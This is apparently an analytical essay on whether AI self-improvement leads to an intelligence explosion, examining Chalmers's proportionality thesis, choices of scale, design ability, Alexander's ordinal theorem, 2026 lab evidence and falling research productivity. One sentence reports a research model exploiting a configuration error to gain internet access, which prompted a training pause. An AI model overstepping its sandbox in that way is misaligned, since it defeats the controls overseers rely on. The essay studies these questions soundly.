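| Levelling: D(x) = 1 + x/2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 | never |
| Additive: D(x) = x + 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 198 |
| Slowing: D(x) = 1.1x + 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.14 | 32 |
| Proportional: D(x) = 1.5x | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12 |

Only the proportional function satisfies strict tracking, but the additive and slowing functions also reach level 100. With the slowing function, the gain per generation keeps falling, from 50% at the human level to 14% at level 10 and about 10% at level 100, yet the 32nd machine is still more than 100 times as intelligent as a human. Chalmers therefore assumes more than he needs. Showing that proportionality fails is not enough to show that the series ends short of superintelligence. For the series to end short, D(x)/x has to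 fall to 1 before the machines reach superintelligence, or fall towards 1 so quickly that the total gain is too small to get them there.

The additive function satisfies the thesis if δ is a fixed difference, but not if it is a fixed ratio. Which version a defender has in mind matters most for the timetable. At one generation a year, the proportional series reaches 100 in 12 years, while the additive series takes almost two centuries, longer than the decades Chalmers allowed. He supports "soon after" separately, by assuming that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains.

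Even the full thesis gives only exponential growth if every generation takes equally long. Thorstad observes that most models of an intelligence explosion involve hyperbolic growth, which would become infinite at a definite date. Superintelligence as Chalmers describes it does not require hyperbolic growth. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would rise about a thousandfold in 20 years.

Chalmers also accepts that the thesis may not hold for all possible systems or without limit, and he offers two restricted versions. The first requires the thesis to hold only within one class of systems, such as machines with a certain kind of architecture. Humans must be able to build an AI+ in that class, and each machine in it must be able to build a successor that also belongs to it. The second requires the thesis to hold only for a limited number of generations, say 100. If superintelligence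 means 100 times human intelligence, a gain of 4.7% per generation would then be enough. If G must rise a thousandfold before H has risen enough, the gain must be about 7.2%.

These restrictions make the thesis much easier to believe, but they do not combine well. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers says that he does not expect a single extendible method to lead all the way from AI to AI++, and that more intelligent systems will probably keep finding new methods. If so, the class must include machines that nobody has yet imagined, and evidence about those is hard to get. With a narrow class, engineers could at least measure the gains from the first few generations. But the forecast would then be that gains in one branch of engineering will stay above roughly 5% for 100 generations, and three or four good generations would be weak evidence for that.

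The series could start with a program much less intelligent than a human, provided that it and each of its successors could reliably design something better. Chalmers mentions this possibility but thinks humans are the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence, and Eurisko's early stall gives no reason to disagree with him.

### Which scale?

The figures in the table also depend on the scale. Chalmers concedes that his argument would fail on a certain kind of logarithmic scale. On such a scale, we can keep humans at 1 and put the machines of the proportional series at 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each machine then exceeds its maker by exactly 1, so the ratio between generations falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33, and strict tracking fails even though the machines are the same. The machine that was 100 times as intelligent as a human on the original scale is about 12 times as intelligent on this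 one.

Thorstad notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He also cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. Thorstad infers that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. He invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure on which progress has been exponential.

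In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the Elo rating, the usual measure of chess skill, is a logarithm of playing strength. In the underlying statistical model, the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A program with a 400-point Elo lead should score about ten points for every one its opponent scores. With an 800-point lead it should score about 100, and with a 1,200-point lead about 1,000. Each 400-point gain in rating therefore multiplies strength by ten. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in chess has been linear or exponential.

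So the chess ratings do not show that progress has been slow, and Thorstad cannot use them as he does without first arguing that Elo is the right scale for intelligence. He is still right that counting transistors is a poor way to measure intelligence, and anyone who says that machines have become 33 million times more intelligent needs to explain what that means. The remark about Elo also doesn't apply directly to protein folding or weather prediction, whose scores are not ratings of players. Nor does it support Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which compares designers with the machines they design, because a chess program doesn't design anything.

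We can reduce the dependence on scale by defining AI++ as a machine that can do certain things, such as finding in an afternoon a proof that mathematicians have failed to find for a century. The number of generations it takes to reach such a machine is the same on every scale. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse is vague, but it has this advantage over his figure of 100 times human intelligence. However, we lose the neat proof, because strict tracking is a statement about ratios.

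Ord calls two measures "similar" when one grows without bound if and only if the other does. Playing strength and its logarithm are similar, because if strength grows without bound, so does its logarithm. People who use similar measures will therefore agree on whether a series of machines has an upper bound, even if they disagree about whether its growth is linear or exponential. The levelling series, which approaches 2, appeared to explode when it was relabelled as 2, 4, 8 because the new measure was not similar to the original.

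Accepting that there is no bound is still far from accepting that superintelligence will arrive. Ord gives the example of a system that gains 1/n in its nth round of improvement. Its total gain eventually exceeds any number, but so slowly that a system starting from 1 would need more than 10⁴² rounds to reach 100. The gains have no fixed minimum size δ, yet their sum does not converge as McDermott's does. The limit on the number of generations therefore matters as much as the absence of a ceiling.

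A measure can also grow without bound while the ability it is supposed to measure does not. Suppose a system fails one task in ten, and each new generation makes a tenth as many mistakes as the one before. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 and has no upper limit, but the share of tasks done correctly rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and cannot exceed 100%. Ord notes that if the first measure became infinite, the system would merely be perfectly reliable.

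He thinks a widely used measure of AI progress is somewhat like this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer work in METR's tests perfectly and at any length. It might still be bad at learning from few examples or at having original ideas, and other systems might solve much harder problems with much less compute. Ord makes the same point about computing efficiency. Even unlimited computing power might not make present methods succeed at tasks whose answers can't be scored cleanly. In Chalmers's proof, these would be failures of loose tracking, where G is the time horizon or computing efficiency and H is broad intellectual ability.

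In late 2026, the leaders of the AI company OpenAI suggested flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a machine may be, which made the choice of a measure a practical problem. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, they put forward perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as the closest thing to an IQ for models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it in different ways, which makes comparisons difficult. Lower perplexity is better, but no model can get below a certain floor because text is partly unpredictable. Models near that floor might have almost the same score but differ enormously in what they can do.

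### From "can" to "will"

Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for things that can keep a machine from creating what it is able to create, and he divides them into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters arise when those who could build the next machine do not want to, or when somebody stops them. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely, and they can affect machines as well as people. Designers might build an AI+ that has no wish for a successor, or the AI+ might realise that a successor would be against its interests. A single AI+ that strongly wanted to create a better one could be enough to continue the series, but if it was not the first AI+, others might keep it under control.

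In 2026 AI companies began to provide real examples by delaying training. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 30 November Anthropic put off the main training of its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues and that Amodei wants a law to stop anyone from using a significantly stronger new model to improve later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days.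 Such a law would apply to the step from AIₙ to AIₙ₊₁. Pauses of days or weeks only delay the next machine, and ending the series would take a lasting ban. Chalmers doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the matter at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not attempt prevention, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

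### What the commentators attacked

A journal symposium on the 2010 paper drew 26 commentaries, and Chalmers counted about seven of them as wholeheartedly sceptical. Most of these questioned the early premises or the notion of intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn worried that machines would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could build these in, and that the argument works just as well if intelligence is a matter of understanding. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander thought that designing something more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that people could copy a brain, or train a machine, without understanding in detail how it works.

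According to the theory of computation, a system that can do only what ordinary computers can do can never create one that computes more than any ordinary computer can. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from this that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. His objection is weak because it assumes that superintelligence would need that extra power. As Chalmers points out, mice, apes and Einstein may all fall within the range of what ordinary computers can do, and there is no sign that Einstein was near the top of that range.

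Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture advances as well, so humanity would reach AI++ anyway. Chalmers thinks that a rise of 90 points over 300 years, which is what that rate implies, might produce something at the level of AI+. It would still fall far short of AI++, which is as far above humans as humans are above mice. The objection helps show that the amplification premise contributes a large increase within decades.

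Chalmers expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he said the success of his arguments might largely depend on. McDermott came closest, with his shrinking series and his doubt that any method can be extended without limit.

The best test of the thesis came from a teacher in the audience at Chalmers's talk at Berkeley. Suppose we teach someone to be a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so the superteacher could produce even better teachers, who could produce better ones still, causing a "teaching explosion". This argument follows Good's wording almost exactly, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. Chalmers doubts that we could train a superteacher. He also doubts proportionality here, since the pupils of a teacher who is 10%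 better need not become 10% better teachers, and returns may diminish because the human brain has limited capacity.

A defender of the original argument can reply that teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have, while a designer can give a machine a larger or differently organised brain. This difference suggests that machines have more room to improve than pupils do. But it doesn't show that a more intelligent designer would make proportionately better use of that room, which the thesis also requires.

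## Is a more intelligent machine a better designer of machines?

The a fortiori argument requires the smarter machine to be the better designer of machines. Good did not have to argue for this in 1965, because his definition of an ultraintelligent machine includes superhuman skill at designing machines. A laboratory would therefore have to test its machine on design before calling it ultraintelligent, and the definition is no reason to expect that the machine will pass.

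With a looser definition, the inference fails. Suppose we rate a machine on ten activities, and the best human scores 100 on each. If the machine scores 150 on nine of them and 60 on machine design, its average is 141. Most people would call it more intelligent than any human, yet it is worse at designing machines than the people who built it. Chalmers's definition of AI+ allows such a machine, because two systems with the same intelligence value can have very different strengths.

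Thinking of changes to try, writing the code, running the experiments and judging the results are different skills, and machine design needs all of them. A human team might try 100 ideas a month, of which one in ten is good, and find ten improvements. A machine that writes code five times as fast but has poor judgement might try 500 ideas a month, of which one in a hundred is good, and find only five.

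Loosemore (2011), writing with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, concedes in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that a machine might have general intelligence and still be no use to an AI laboratory. If it were only clever enough to do odd jobs around the house, for example, growth would continue at the speed of human thought. Loosemore and Goertzel therefore reserve the name "first AGI" for a machine that can compete with the best human minds, and date the explosion from the day a well-qualified one starts work at a research laboratory. This repeats Good's solution of including design ability in the starting point.

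### Turing and the average person

Chalmers uses Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, as his historical evidence. He suggests that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an ordinary person, yet Turing designed a computer, while an ordinary person designs nothing important. If small differences in design ability produce such large differences in what people design, a slightly better designer than Turing should do better still.

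Thorstad objects that the example comes from a single moment, and the most favourable one available. In Turing's day nobody had yet made the easy discoveries or run short of resources. Sceptics about the intelligence explosion can accept that better designers once built proportionately better machines and still doubt that this will continue through many rounds of improvement.

His second objection is that Chalmers starts with Turing's skill as a designer and ends with a conclusion about intelligence. Thorstad says that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could try to avoid the problem by arguing about design ability throughout, since his proof works for any capacity that feeds back into itself. But then the machines Turing designed would also need to have had design ability, and it is not obvious that they had any.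 It is also unclear why we should call the gap between Turing and an average person small, since his achievements are a good reason to think it was large.

The first objection is right, and comparing a computer to nothing has a further problem. Suppose everyone above a certain level of skill can design a working computer, all their computers are equally good, and everyone below that level fails. Then the results of people just below and just above that level differ as much as they could, but the best-design function is flat everywhere above it. So even an enormous gap between success and failure would not show that a designer better than Turing could have built a better machine.

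The second objection is weakened by the fact that most of the brilliant people who failed to design a computer in the 1930s and 1940s never tried, or knew nothing about the subject. A fair test of whether intelligence helps would compare people with the same training, interests and equipment. It would be surprising if intelligence made no difference among them. The a fortiori argument requires only some difference, while Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires a large one. But if we have to hold training and equipment fixed, we concede that a designer's success also depends heavily on them.

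### One engineer or a whole civilisation

Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, but thousands of people build a modern AI system together, using chips, programming tools and mathematics that others developed. A machine could therefore surpass each of these people individually and still be a worse designer than the whole group.

Hanson made a version of this objection in 2008, in the debate that he and Yudkowsky later published. He imagined a company, UberTool, that asks investors to pay for tools that each help improve the others. The company would keep the improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to take over most industries. Hanson agrees that tools can improve one another this way, but says that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

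Hanson thinks Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying the plan. He doubts that it would have helped Engelbart much to travel forward in time and see a demonstration of modern software. Useful tools depend on a few big ideas and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. Engelbart's team was too small to supply these, and Hanson asks why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, should do better.

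Yudkowsky answered that the key factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thinks this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he could not see why AI systems would build on their earlier successes any more than human tool-makers do.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, stated the objection more generally in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in language, books, tools and institutions. No individual has ever designed something more intelligent than themselves, and he expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI. He thinks such an AI would also be just one contributor to a much larger process, and could not build a more intelligent AI alone, just as no person can.

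In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs suitable surroundings, but argues that what it can do with them still depends greatly on the brain. A chimpanzee raised among people is surrounded by human civilisation but does not become an engineer. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that surroundings explain everything. The argument is weaker for a machine only slightly above the human level, because its advantage over us may be smaller than ours over chimpanzees.

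Earlier that autumn Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from the rules alone. After three days of playing against itself, it was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, so it did not need the knowledge that human players had built up over centuries. But the program could play millions of games in those three days, and it learned who had won each one. An AI designer has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and training a large model can take months.

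A machine that designs AI systems can also use what civilisation has accumulated. If it works in the laboratory that built it, it can read the same papers, run the same programs and consult the same staff as the human researchers there. This greatly weakens Chollet's argument, because the machine only has to use these resources better than people do, rather than recreate them.

A machine that is a better designer than one researcher may still be far worse than a whole laboratory. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, each with a design ability of 1, and that its ability is the sum of theirs. Replacing one researcher with a machine whose ability is 1.5 raises the total to 1,000.5, an improvement of 0.05 per cent. But the laboratory can copy the machine. Together, 667 copies would match the researchers, and 1,000 would be 50 per cent better. Adding abilities like this is crude, and whether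 many weaker researchers can replace a better one is a separate question, but the example shows how a machine that outperforms one person could, when copied, outperform a whole organisation.

According to Chalmers, Solomonoff in 1985 discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers alongside the growth in their speed. Good had gone further in 1962, writing that machines could communicate so closely that they acted as one, while human committees have to rely on speech. If the links were tight enough, he wrote, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

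Good underestimated how much work cooperation takes. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about how much work an achievement takes, gives a very small example. Two programs each receive a 0 or a 1 and must report whether the two digits differ. A single program that sees both digits needs five operations. Two programs with fixed roles, one to send its digit and one to report the answer, need 13 in total. Without fixed roles, both programs send and both report, which takes 18.

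Identical copies have one advantage over human colleagues, which is that any copy can take any role. When workers differ, somebody has to find out who can do what. If each of 100 jobs suits exactly one of 100 workers, a manager who can only try people out may need as many as 4,950 trials to find the right arrangement. Copies still have to decide which of them takes which role, and Sunehag notes that identical programs can do this only if something distinguishes them.

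Measurements of real agents (AI systems that act on a computer over many steps) suggest that cooperation takes considerable extra work. Sunehag cites Toby Ord's analysis of results that OpenAI published for groups of agents on a security benchmark. To reach the same score, four agents needed about twice as many tokens (words or parts of words that the model writes) in total as one agent, and 16 needed about four times as many. If all agents write at the same speed, the group of 16 would still finish in about a quarter of the time, so cooperation can be worthwhile even when it is wasteful.

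Such groups can also be very large. According to Sunehag, OpenAI said in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The agents worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. A paper posted the next day used a language model to examine the formal version of the proof and derive a further result from it. Machines can therefore work together in large numbers, and others can build on their results, which is much of what Chollet means by civilisation. But the problem was in mathematics, where a computer can check each step of a formal proof without training a model.

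Laboratories also still depend on people outside them. They train their models on public code from many projects and buy practice tasks from companies that employ experts to write them. Sunehag cites a report by one such company, Scale AI, that nearly half of its new projects for training models in early 2026 involved environments in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. If machines took over all the work inside a laboratory, they would still have to rely on this outside supply or replace it.

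### Does a designer have to understand itself?

Loosemore and Goertzel say an intelligence explosion absolutely requires a machine smart enough to understand its own design. They think a machine with the full range of human abilities would automatically meet this requirement, because some humans would already understand its design.

Loosemore and Goertzel's essay appeared in a 2012 book with a reply by the futurist Peter Bishop. Bishop points out that humans do not understand their own design, and may still not understand it after building an AGI. If people can build an intelligent machine without understanding themselves, the machine should be able to do the same. He adds that if the machine is a neural network, even its makers may not know why it reaches its judgements.

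The disagreement is partly about whether a neural network's design is its training program or the numbers that training produces. Engineers understand the program, since they wrote it, but they know little about what the numbers do. A machine with access to the laboratory's files could understand the program as well as its makers do. It could change the program and train a successor without knowing what any particular number in its own network is for.

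Bishop is right that a machine doesn't need to understand itself completely to build a successor, and Chalmers gave a similar answer to Aleksander. But Bishop's argument shows only that the machine is no worse off than its makers. If they found their best design by trial and error, without knowing why any change worked, a machine that understands just as little may have to search the same way, and it is unclear how much its intelligence would help. A machine that understood why its network works could skip much of the search. Understanding may therefore affect how much better the machine is at design than its makers.

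Bishop concedes that it is hard to defend the view that the first AGI would be the last intelligent device anyone invents, since humans would already have shown that one intelligent species can create another. But he doubts that the next one would come quickly, because the only example we would have is humanity's creation of AGI, which by his count took some 50,000 years.

### What a designer can know about its creation

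Samuel Alexander's theorem that a lone AGI cannot create a more intelligent one also depends on the designer's understanding, though of its successor rather than of itself. The proof has little bearing on engineering.

Alexander begins with a class of computer programs. A program belongs to the class if everything it prints does too. A program that prints nothing therefore qualifies, and it has rank 0. A program that prints that program has rank 1, one that prints the rank 1 program has rank 2, and so on. A program that runs forever, printing all of these, has rank ω, the first infinite ordinal, and a program that prints that one has rank ω + 1. In general, the rank of a program is the smallest ordinal above the ranks of everything it prints.

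A machine's intelligence is then the smallest ordinal above the ranks of all the programs it knows to be in the class. Alexander defends this measure because each real advance to higher ordinals requires a new idea. Going from ω to ω + 1 only repeats an earlier step, but going from the finite ranks to ω requires noticing a pattern.

Suppose a machine X creates a machine Y by itself, knows Y's code, and knows that everything Y believes is true.

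1. Imagine that somebody orders Y to spend eternity listing the programs it knows to be in the class.
2. Since X knows Y's code, X can write a program P that would print exactly this list. It does not have to run P.
3. Since X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that everything on the list really is in the class. So it knows that P is in the class too.
4. The rank of P is the smallest ordinal above everything on Y's list, which is exactly Y's intelligence.
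5. X's intelligence is above the rank of every program that X knows to be in the class, including P. So X is more intelligent than Y.

No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so a line of machines that create one another under these conditions must end. X cannot avoid this limit by designing Y partly at random, because if X knows that Y will be truthful whatever the random outcome, it must know this about every machine that could result. The same limit applies to a machine that modifies itself if it knows the modified version's code and knows that the modified version is truthful.

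Two machines can avoid the result by keeping their parts of the code secret from each other, as an earlier section explained. But copying one machine to get a partner may not be enough. If a single machine built both parents, and could work out from their code what their child would be like and that it would be truthful, the child still ranks below that machine.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* presents the theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion, though it concludes only that sufficiently advanced machines would not make an explosion certain. It also restates the result without the word "intelligence", for readers who reject the measure. In this version, there is no endless series of machines in which each endorses the next, where endorsing a machine means knowing its code and knowing that it is truthful.

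An exact copy of a machine is just as intelligent as the original, so the theorem implies that no machine can endorse its own copy. The machine can still make the copy, but it can't know both the copy's code and that everything the copy believes is true. Similarly, the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from building a better successor without a guarantee that everything the successor believes is true. Engineers never have such a guarantee, so they test a new network on a sample of problems and release it if it makes few enough mistakes.

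Alexander himself says that Y may be so much faster than X, and so much better at solving problems, that X could never simulate it in practice. A line of machines could then cure diseases and design better chips for a very long time, even as each machine ranked lower on this scale than the one before. He also suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures. So the theorem does not refute the premise that a smarter machine is a better designer. It is an obstacle only for a designer that will build only what it can completely vouch for.

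### A test for better designers

A laboratory that wants to know whether its newest model is a better designer than the previous one has to decide what to measure. Sunehag proposes comparing systems by the work they need, counted for instance in computing steps, as well as by what they achieve. A system has a better grasp of a task if it can reach the same level with less work and no extra hints. A system with a poor grasp may still succeed by doing much more work, which he calls grind.

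Sunehag then applies this to the task of building a better system. A newer system shows positive recursive gain over an older one under two conditions. First, the older system must have helped to produce the newer one, in the sense that changing some part of the older system would have changed the result. Second, the newer system must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than the older one needed, or a larger improvement with the same work and information. His definition of recursive self-improvement requires such gains to happen repeatedly along a line of systems, which makes it narrower than the broad usage of the term.

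A machine can be better at reaching an existing level without being better at improving further. Suppose a model of 2025 takes a month to write a training program as good as the best one of 2024, and a model of 2026 does it in a day. The newer model might still need a year to make an equally large improvement on the best program of 2026, because the easy improvements have already been made. Sunehag therefore measures each improvement from the system that produced it rather than from a fixed starting point.

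The word "comparable" raises the problem of scale again. The table applies Sunehag's criterion to four best-design functions, assuming that humans at level 1 build a machine at level 1.5 and that the machine has the same resources. It shows improvements first as differences and then as percentages.

| Function | Humans improve on themselves by | The machine improves on itself by | Recursive gain in differences? | Recursive gain in percentages? |
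|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling: D(x) = 1 + x/2 | 0.5 (50%) | 0.25 (17%) | no | no |
| Additive: D(x) = x + 0.5 | 0.5 (50%) | 0.5 (33%) | no | no |
| Proportional: D(x) = 1.5x | 0.5 (50%) | 0.75 (50%) | yes | no |
| Accelerating: D(x) = x + x²/2 | 0.5 (50%) | 1.125 (75%) | yes | yes |

The proportional and additive functions both lead to superintelligence, but neither shows any recursive gain when measured in percentages. A series can therefore fail Sunehag's test and still reach superintelligence. The test detects designers who get better at improving. The a fortiori argument doesn't require such designers, and neither does Chalmers's argument if improvements are measured in percentages.

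Passing the test a few times doesn't guarantee much either, because the number of steps needed for an improvement of a fixed size can't keep falling forever. If the improvement takes 1,000 steps at first and each generation saves at least one step, at most 999 generations can do so before the series has to move on to larger improvements.

Sunehag also insists on counting human and machine work separately, since the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose one generation of a model takes 10,000 hours of researchers' time and a million hours of machine time to develop, and the next takes 1,000 hours and five million. If the laboratory can supply 100 researcher hours and 100,000 machine hours a day, and both kinds of work can proceed at once, the first project takes 100 days, limited by researcher time, and the second takes 50, limited by machine time. Development time halves even though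 machine work increases fivefold, so someone who measured only development time would think that the designers had become much more efficient, and someone who measured only electricity use would think the opposite.

### What present systems can do

By late 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial part of AI research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. If that is right, Claude helps to produce its successors and so meets the first of Sunehag's two conditions.

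The index measures how much of the work the model leads, so it does not directly address the second. A company may hand over work because the model does it better than people, or because the model does it well enough and costs less. The 26% may also be mostly the easier work. Anthropic says it used its own models to rate the work, so if a model overestimates how independently it acts, the figure will be too high. Someone outside the company would need to rate a sample of the same projects before we could rely much on the exact number.

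A second set of figures from Anthropic comes closer to measuring design ability. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with an earlier Claude model to about 52 times with a later one. Because the task stayed the same, the increase is evidence that more capable models are better at one part of a designer's job. This supports the premise that the best-design function rises.

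This is only one part of designing a better machine, however. A program that trains the same model 52 times faster still produces the same model, much as the self-improving compiler produced the same code. The benefit comes when the laboratory uses the saved computing time for a larger model or more experiments. Recursive gain also requires the later model to improve on today's best training program more easily than the earlier one would. The test does not measure this, because it starts from the same slow program each time.

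In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a human had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

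This claim bears on a more modest premise, that a machine can do whatever its makers can do. An intern-level machine that needs help with most half-day tasks does not yet meet that standard, although a laboratory can get a lot of useful work out of thousands of them. Human direction also makes it hard to say who the designer is. If a researcher chooses the problem, defines it well and steps in when the agent goes wrong, both contributed to the success, and we can't assume that the agent would have succeeded alone.

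The only one of these results from outside the companies is less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

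Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when somebody else answers their question in a different way. But people who have spent months on a problem are also well placed to notice when an answer misses the point, and here the agents had to answer an open question rather than speed up a program. The agents could evidently build what a research project needs, but they failed to produce a result that experts would accept. To do that, a designer has to decide which experiments are worth running and what they show.

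## What if each improvement is harder to find than the last?

A machine that was better than its makers at every part of AI research would still face a harder problem than they did, because they would already have made the improvements that were easiest to find. Suppose a laboratory needed 12 months for its latest improvement, and the machine it built does the same research twice as fast. If the next improvement takes one and a half times as much work, the machine needs nine months. If it takes three times as much, the machine needs 18 months, so progress slows even though the machine works twice as fast.

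The a fortiori argument compares two designers on the same task, so it does not show which of these will happen. That depends on whether designers improve faster than the remaining work grows. Most of the evidence on how fast the work grows comes from economics.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity, which is the progress made per unit of research. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen.

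Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept this up for decades, but the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad, who uses the study in his case against an intelligence explosion, gives the period as 1971 to 2014, so the number of researchers needed grew by about 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in every industry, product and group of firms they examined.

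Thorstad adds two examples. A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar bought roughly half as much growth as before.

Some of this decline may have other causes. For instance, drug regulators became stricter over the same decades, which made it more expensive to get a drug approved, however easy it was to discover. But unrelated causes are unlikely to explain the decline in so many fields.

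Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, and by that measure researchers became much less productive at doubling the number of transistors on a chip. But a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling in 1971, so researchers became much more productive in terms of the number of transistors added.

### Does the difficulty belong to the problem or the researcher?

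Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The easily fooled fish in shallow water are caught first, which leaves shrewder ones in deeper water. Catching one takes minutes at first, then hours, then weeks. He argues that machines would have the same trouble, because this depletion is "a feature of problems, not agents" and any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries early.

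He allows one exception, which is that machines would cope better than humans with the growing amount researchers must learn before they can contribute anything. He also points out that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research achieves, so it is compatible with machines that think faster, remember more and do far more research than people.

Thorstad is right that machines would use up their easy discoveries too, but which discoveries are easy depends partly on who is looking. An improvement that requires keeping a million lines of code in mind at once may be almost impossible for a person to find but routine for a machine, so a new kind of researcher could start with a fresh supply of easy discoveries. One reader commenting on Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper, posted on an online forum, argues that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design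 anything smarter than themselves. If so, many of the possible improvements may be too hard for humans to find.

This is a reason to expect some quick progress when machines take over the research, but only until they have made the improvements that they can find and humans couldn't. For them never to run short of improvements, each generation would have to be able to find much harder ones than the last could, and that is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

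So Thorstad is probably right that ideas will get harder for machines to find. He adds, correctly, that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of improvement. But the amount of research can also grow over those rounds.

### The condition for acceleration

The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that includes both effects. Toby Ord gives it in this form in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where the sign ^ marks a power:

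dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in one another's way. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as much, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate.
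- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the percentage by which technology improves per unit of time:

growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as technology advances. If β is 1, for example, the rate halves every time A doubles. According to Jones, technology has nevertheless grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, grew exponentially too.

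AI changes this because better technology can itself supply more researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A be their efficiency, meaning how much research labour they get out of a given amount of compute. If C is the compute available, then L = C·A. Doubling the efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Replacing L by C·A gives:

growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

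If C stays fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. When λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. When λ equals β, growth is exponential, and when λ is smaller, growth slows down. The returns ratio r is λ/β, so progress accelerates when r > 1.

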